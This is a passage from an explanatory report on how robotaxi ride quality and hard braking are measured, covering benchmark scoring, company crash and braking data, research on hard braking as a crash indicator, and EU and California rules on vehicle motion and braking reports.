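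Gates can reward excessive caution as well. Wang and colleagues recommend that NAVSIM add a penalty for driving too slowly, because a planner that keeps away from all other vehicles can do well in a replay and then get stuck in real traffic. They also want researchers to publish the separate scores, not only the total. Separate scores would also make comfort easier to judge, because a planner with a total of 90 could have lost its points by driving slowly or by braking hard.

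On balance, the collision gate is worth keeping, with some credit for planners that reduce the speed of an impact. Grading the comfort test would be more useful than raising its weight. A higher weight would achieve little in the first version of NAVSIM, because nearly every planner already gets full marks for comfort. A graded test would distinguish a planner that usually brakes at 2 m/s² from one that usually brakes at 4 m/s², which now get the same comfort score.

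Version 2 partly addresses the usual objection to stricter limits, which is that they would penalise necessary emergency stops. According to Chen and colleagues, its corrected scoring software doesn't penalise a planner for failing history comfort in a recorded scene if the human driver failed it too. With the same exception, designers could lower the braking limit to about 2.5 or 3 m/s² for ordinary driving and still allow a hard stop where the human driver also needed one. They would still need to handle scenes where the human driver avoided trouble by slowing down earlier, because a planner that starts the test a moment before the hazard may not be able to do the same.

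## How is ride quality judged on public roads?

Companies have no common standard for judging ride quality on public roads. They can record all of a robotaxi's movements and ask passengers to rate every trip, but most published figures are about crashes. Counting hard braking can help find problems, although the evidence linking it to crashes comes from human drivers and may not apply to software. EU law limits how abruptly a self-driving vehicle may move when its passengers are standing or unbelted. California sets no such limit, but makes companies report some of the hard braking that happens during testing.

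### What companies can measure

An automated driving system already tracks the car's speed and acceleration, so a company can count hard-braking events per thousand miles at almost no extra cost. The count depends heavily on the threshold for hard braking. With a threshold of 3 m/s², a car that makes all its stops at 2 m/s² and one that makes them all at 2.9 m/s² both have a count of zero, though passengers in the second car feel a force 45% stronger.

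A company could show this difference by publishing the median and 99th percentile of its peak braking, sideways acceleration and jerk, which would describe both the ordinary ride and its worst moments. It should calculate these per manoeuvre, because time spent stopped at red lights would otherwise make the ride look smoother than it is. Jerk figures would be comparable between companies only if they filtered their data in the same way.

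Passengers' ratings can reflect things that motion data miss, such as close following or a stop for no visible reason. But a rating out of five for a whole trip may also reflect a long wait or a dirty seat. Test staff can say exactly when something bothered them and whether there was anything in the road. Because they ride in these cars every day, though, an odd manoeuvre may bother them less than it would a first-time passenger.

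### Motional's search for a metric

Motional, the company behind the nuPlan benchmark, has tried to work out which movements passengers dislike. In a company article that Self Drive News republished in shortened form, product lead Eliseo Miranda says "there's really no industry-standard on what scenarios or situations matter most to users". The team's questions included how quickly a robotaxi should pull away from a green light and how sharply it should turn. The team also describes a problem on motorway exits, where a car follows the painted line too closely and then has to turn suddenly.

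Motional's engineers collected feedback during test rides but found it hard to identify reliably which sequence of events had made a passenger uncomfortable. If a passenger complains just after the car brakes for a cyclist, the cause could be the braking, a late response or the sight of the cyclist, and each would need a different fix. If the passenger gives only one rating at the end of the ride, the engineers must also work out which of perhaps twenty stops and turns it refers to.

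A member of Motional's research team claims that "comfort will drive adoption", but the evidence on repeat customers doesn't establish this. Motional claims to have driven more than 2 million miles without an at-fault accident. Cars that brake unnecessarily could still have such a record, because the driver behind usually gets the blame for a rear-end crash.

### What companies publish

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage for each area, including 92 million miles in Phoenix and 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area up to June 2026. It compares its crash rates with estimates for human drivers and counts crashes regardless of fault. Its crash figures can therefore include a rear-end crash after unnecessary braking, but not an injury to a passenger when there was no impact.

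Other companies don't share the mileage needed for such comparisons, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Without it, a lower crash count than Waymo's could mean that a company's vehicles drive more safely or only that they have driven less.

Tech Brew (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, for example, had 14 crashes in its first months, a rate nearly four times that of human drivers. With so few crashes, the true rate could easily be half or one and a half times the reported one. The comparison also depends on how minor bumps are counted for human drivers, because Axios reports that about half of all their crashes go unreported. These crash figures don't measure how smoothly Tesla's cars drive.

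Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over the same distance, but only 40% fewer in which another vehicle hit them from behind. Such crashes therefore make up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's total as of human drivers' total.

A high percentage of rear-end collisions in a fleet's crash record is weak evidence that its vehicles brake badly. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a study in which 58% of automated vehicles' crashes in the state between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. Some of these vehicles may have braked abruptly, but a fleet that avoids most other kinds of crash would have a high percentage of rear-end collisions even if it braked perfectly.

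Figures for hard braking itself are harder to find. NHTSA had to open investigations to get them from Cruise and Zoox.

### Does hard braking predict crashes?

Hard braking by human drivers indicates risk, though not very precisely. Insurers have used it for decades, along with speeding and phone use, to predict which customers will crash, according to GHSA's *A Data Driven Action Plan for Safer Roads* (2025). GHSA, which represents US state highway safety offices, released the plan with a company that analyses driving data.

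The most detailed recent evidence concerns roads rather than drivers. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on more than 165,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. The braking data came from cars using Google's Android Auto for navigation. A summary by two of the researchers, *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026), defines hard braking as deceleration above 3 m/s².

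The team used a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. It allowed for the amount of traffic, the length and type of road, the number of lanes and the presence of ramps. Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the strength of the link differed greatly. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, their estimates imply the following:

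| Change in hard-braking rate | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 17% more crashes | 1.4% more crashes |
| Rises tenfold | 70% more crashes | 5% more crashes |

Both links are statistically significant, but the one in California is tiny. The researchers suggest that differences in traffic, roads and driving habits could explain the gap between the states.

The main example is a merge between two motorways in the San Francisco Bay Area, where drivers braked hard about 70 times as often as on an average California motorway and there was a crash roughly every six weeks. Hard braking was a correct sign of danger here, but by the California estimate, 70 times as much of it is associated with only about 9% more crashes. Having a ramp is associated with about 3.5 times as many, so a road engineer could have guessed from a map that the merge was dangerous.

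Hard braking is still useful because it is common. In one month, the researchers saw it on 18 times as many stretches of road as had reported crashes. A road authority could use hard-braking data to find a dangerous junction before several people get hurt. Google sells these data to road authorities, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work.

The study's braking data came from September 2025 and its crash data from the previous ten years, so it mainly captures lasting features of a road. It can't show that an increase in hard braking comes before an increase in crashes, which is what "leading indicator" normally means.

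Other research links harsh braking to crashes. In *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure*, each additional harsh-braking event on a stretch of road was associated with about 1% more expected crashes. *Connected Vehicle Trajectory Data* (2025) cites an estimate of about 147 hard-braking events for every crash in motorway work zones.

The ratio of hard-braking events to crashes varies too much to convert hard braking into an expected number of crashes. Based on Li and colleagues' averages, there are roughly 600 events per crash on California's motorways and 4,000 on its local roads. Based on NHTSA's figures, there are about 760 for Cruise. Different thresholds for hard braking explain some of this variation, but not the gap between motorways and local roads, where the threshold was the same.

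Road type matters even more when comparing fleets. Drivers in California braked hard about ten times as often per mile on local roads as on motorways, while the crash rate was only about 1.5 times as high. A robotaxi company that moved half its driving from local roads to motorways could therefore cut its hard-braking rate by almost half without improving its software.

### Why the link may not apply to software

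Li and colleagues cite two conditions for using near-misses as a substitute for crashes. Near-misses and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should tend to rise and fall together.

When people drive, hard braking and crashes often have the same cause. A driver who looks at a phone may brake hard one day and crash the next because of the same inattention. An automated driving system, however, can brake hard for a reflection that no human driver would mistake for an obstacle. This risks a rear-end crash, but it doesn't show that the system would miss a pedestrian.

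The reverse error, rating an unsafe car well because it rarely brakes hard, is more dangerous. Uber's car in Tempe never braked for Elaine Herzberg, so her death would not have added to a count of hard braking. Delaying emergency braking, as Uber did, can lower the count while making a fatal crash more likely.

Software also changes faster than human habits. Every car in a fleet may get a new version in the same week, and a link that engineers measured on the old version could be wrong for the new one. Engineers would need to check the link again after each major change to the system's detection, prediction or braking.

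Arora and Li warn that their results are about the risk of particular roads and don't support conclusions about driving behaviour in general. Using the results to rank robotaxi companies would ignore this warning.

### Two fleets with the same crash rate

Suppose two robotaxi fleets each drive 10 million miles on similar streets, and both companies count deceleration above 4 m/s² as hard braking:

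| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 20 | 20 |
| Hard-braking events | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Average number of five-mile rides per event | 1,000 | 250 |

Passengers in fleet B experience hard braking four times as often, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Fleet B probably has lower ride quality and a higher risk of non-collision injuries, especially among passengers who aren't wearing a seat belt.

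The crash figures don't prove that the fleets are equally safe. With only 20 crashes each, one fleet's true crash rate could be nearly twice the other's, but the hard-braking figures don't show which fleet would have the higher rate.

To find out, the companies would have to examine why the cars braked. Suppose reviewers watch the videos and find that 200 of fleet A's hard-braking events and 6,000 of fleet B's were unnecessary. That would mean the fleets braked hard for real hazards about equally often (1,800 and 2,000 times) and that fleet B's main problem is false alarms. Fleet B's engineers should then check whether other drivers are running into its cars.

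If nearly all 8,000 events involved real hazards, fleet B may be detecting them late. Reviewers could check how long each hazard was visible before the car responded. Fleet A's low count would also need checking, because its cars might be braking too gently and passing too close to people, and a company can't discover that by reviewing only the hard stops.

### A standard test for braking

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a more controlled way to compare cars. *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle* (Guo, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated braking tests that vary the car's initial speed and the distance available for stopping. Instruments in the car record acceleration, jerk and how long the braking lasts. The researchers intend the framework as a standard test plan for closed tracks or real roads.

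Speed and distance are sensible choices because together they determine how gently a car can stop. A car travelling at 50 km/h with 40 m available must brake at 2.4 m/s² or more. With only 20 m, the minimum is 4.8 m/s², and the stop would be rough however good the planner was.

Controlling both also reveals differences between planners. From 50 km/h, one planner might brake at a steady 2.4 m/s² over the full 40 m. Another might brake at 1.5 m/s² for the first 20 m and would then need 3.3 m/s² for the rest. Both cars stop at the same line, but the second is moving faster at every point between the start of braking and the line. On an ordinary road, where each car meets different traffic, it would be difficult to tell whether such a difference came from the planner or the situation.

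Engineers would need passengers' ratings to turn the test's measurements into a comfort score, and those ratings might differ between a test track and a busy street. The test also can't measure how often a car brakes for something that isn't there, because the stop is planned.

### What EU law requires

The EU has binding limits on motion, but they cover only some passengers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the requirements an automated driving system must meet for a fully automated vehicle to get official approval. A vehicle intended to carry standing or unrestrained people must not exceed 2.4 m/s² of combined horizontal acceleration or 5 m/s³ of jerk, unless specific traffic rules provide otherwise. It may exceed both limits when the risk justifies it, such as in an emergency.

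"Combined" means that braking and cornering share the same allowance:

√(*a*<sub>long</sub>² + *a*<sub>lat</sub>²) ≤ 2.4 m/s²

On the 100 m bend from the first section, a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h has a sideways acceleration of 1.9 m/s². It can brake there at no more than 1.4 m/s², so it should slow down before the bend. Separate limits of 2.4 m/s² for braking and cornering would allow a combined acceleration of 3.4 m/s².

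The acceleration limit is slightly below the average acceleration at which people holding a pole lost their balance in Hirshfeld's tests, but well above the average for unsupported people. The jerk limit is looser still, because nobody in those tests stayed balanced at 3 m/s³ or more. A shuttle could obey the regulation and still knock over someone looking for a seat. An acceleration of 2.4 m/s² is probably low enough to keep most seated, unbelted people from sliding forward.

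The regulation also sets a target deceleration of no more than 4.0 m/s² for stops after a fault, known as minimal risk manoeuvres, but allows harder braking after a severe failure. Passengers must have a way to request such a stop. This target partly addresses the danger of a stop button that triggers emergency braking, but 4.0 m/s² is still enough to make many standing passengers fall, even if they are holding a pole.

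The regulation requires the system to anticipate other road users so that its braking and acceleration stay stable and "low-dynamic", but it sets no maximum acceleration or jerk for belted passengers in ordinary driving. Because the requirement is vague, an approval authority has to judge whether a car that often brakes at 4 m/s² complies.

The different rules and standards therefore have very different force:

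| Rule or standard | Applies to | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ordinary driving | Vehicles for standing or unrestrained people | 2.4 m/s² combined, 5 m/s³ jerk | Binding, with exceptions |
| EU, ordinary driving | All fully automated vehicles the regulation covers | "Low-dynamic" driving | Binding, no number |
| EU, stop after a fault | All fully automated vehicles the regulation covers | No more than 4.0 m/s² | Required aim, with exceptions |
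| California | Test vehicles on faster roads | Report braking above 5 m/s² | Binding duty to report, not a limit |
| ISO 2631 | Vibration in general | Descriptions of comfort levels | Guidance |

The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added rules for cars that park themselves but did not change these motion limits. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* treats the 2022 regulation as within the scope of the Northern Ireland Protocol, so it may also be relevant in Northern Ireland.

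UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without further commands from the driver. The EU regulation deals with fully automated vehicles separately, so a robotaxi company can't assume that meeting the lane-keeping rule is enough.

### California's braking reports

In the United States, by contrast, neither NHTSA nor anyone else has produced cohesive national safety guidelines for automated vehicles, according to an opinion article in Autonomous Vehicle International. NHTSA can still demand a recall when it finds a defect, as it did with Cruise, but this usually happens after a crash.

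California now collects some evidence earlier. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in April 2026, companies must report braking that meets all of these conditions:

- Deceleration exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second.
- The braking reduces the car's speed by at least 3 m/s (11 km/h).
- The road has a speed limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h).

The rule applies from 120 days after the regulations take effect, and companies then report monthly. It doesn't cover many movements that passengers would dislike, such as a stop at 4 m/s² or a violent swerve. Braking at 5.5 m/s² for half a second doesn't count either, because the car slows by only 2.75 m/s. Unnecessary emergency stops on streets with a 25 mph limit are also exempt, although pedestrians and cyclists are common there.

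The rule's largest gap is that it covers only vehicles with testing permits. Companies can't charge passengers in test vehicles, so they file no braking reports for paid rides. According to the California State Assembly, companies drove just over 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025. Waymo, which has a permit for commercial service, drove 61.5 million miles there between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers.

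The reports should still be more useful than a simple count. The California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025) asks for the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance, the closing speed and the highest braking rate, averaged over half a second. An analyst can use the formula Δ*v*²/(2*d*) to estimate how much braking the situation required:

| Distance | Closing speed | Braking needed | Actual braking | Likely explanation |
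|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 10 m/s | 1.7 m/s² | 6 m/s² | Over-reaction |
| 9 m | 10 m/s | 5.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | Late detection or sudden hazard |

The first explanation would be wrong if the object was braking, because the formula assumes a constant speed. Some errors will also not show up in the reports, because the form records what the software perceived. Companies can choose "no recognized object", but if the software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the report will list a vulnerable road user.

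The California DMV proposed that companies applying to change a driverless testing permit also explain what caused each braking event and what they had done about it. It dropped the idea because the explanations would take too much manual work, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Without them, the department lacks the information that would best distinguish false alarms from good emergency stops, though it can still ask about individual incidents.

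### Are crash rates enough?

Crash rates leave out injuries that happen without a collision. They also take a long time to become informative. Waymo's figures imply roughly one crash with serious injuries or worse for every 90 million miles. A company with the same rate that drove 5 million miles a year would have one about every 18 years, so several years without one would prove very little about its safety.

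People outside the car can also have bad experiences without a crash. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, propose judging an automated car by physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and psychological safety, meaning how safe people feel. Their framework also covers how people perceive the car's behaviour, how much effort it demands from them and how well the car handles the interaction.

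In a driving simulator study, people had to merge with either an automated car or one driven by another person. The researchers recorded whether the merge succeeded, how safe the drivers felt, their workload and their opinion of the other car. They conclude that using all of these measures reveals differences that measuring technical performance alone can miss. The study didn't include passengers, but researchers could similarly ask both a robotaxi passenger and the driver behind about the same stop.

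In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman gives a different reason to look beyond averages, arguing that stories about good rides, bad rides and crashes already shape public opinion. That gives companies a reason to care about ride quality, but it doesn't make an unpleasant ride a safety problem, and regulators should treat ride quality and safety separately.

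The main objection to extra measures is that they could distract regulators and engineers from deaths and serious injuries. California had this problem when, for years, it required companies to report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. The count mixed dangerous failures with routine and precautionary interventions, and the DMV dropped the requirement because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A count of hard braking that mixes false alarms with life-saving stops could be just as uninformative about safety.

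Companies might also tune their vehicles to improve the metric at the expense of safety. If regulators penalized every hard stop, a planner that waited a little longer before braking would score better despite being more likely to hit someone. A single score for comfort and crashes would have the same weakness as the benchmark averages, because thousands of ordinary braking events could outweigh a death.

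These are good reasons to keep the measures separate and to record why a car braked, but they don't justify relying on crashes alone. Regulators could start by requiring companies to report non-collision injuries that need medical treatment. These reports would cover actual harm, and a company couldn't improve its figures by letting its cars brake too late for a pedestrian, because hitting the pedestrian would count as a crash.
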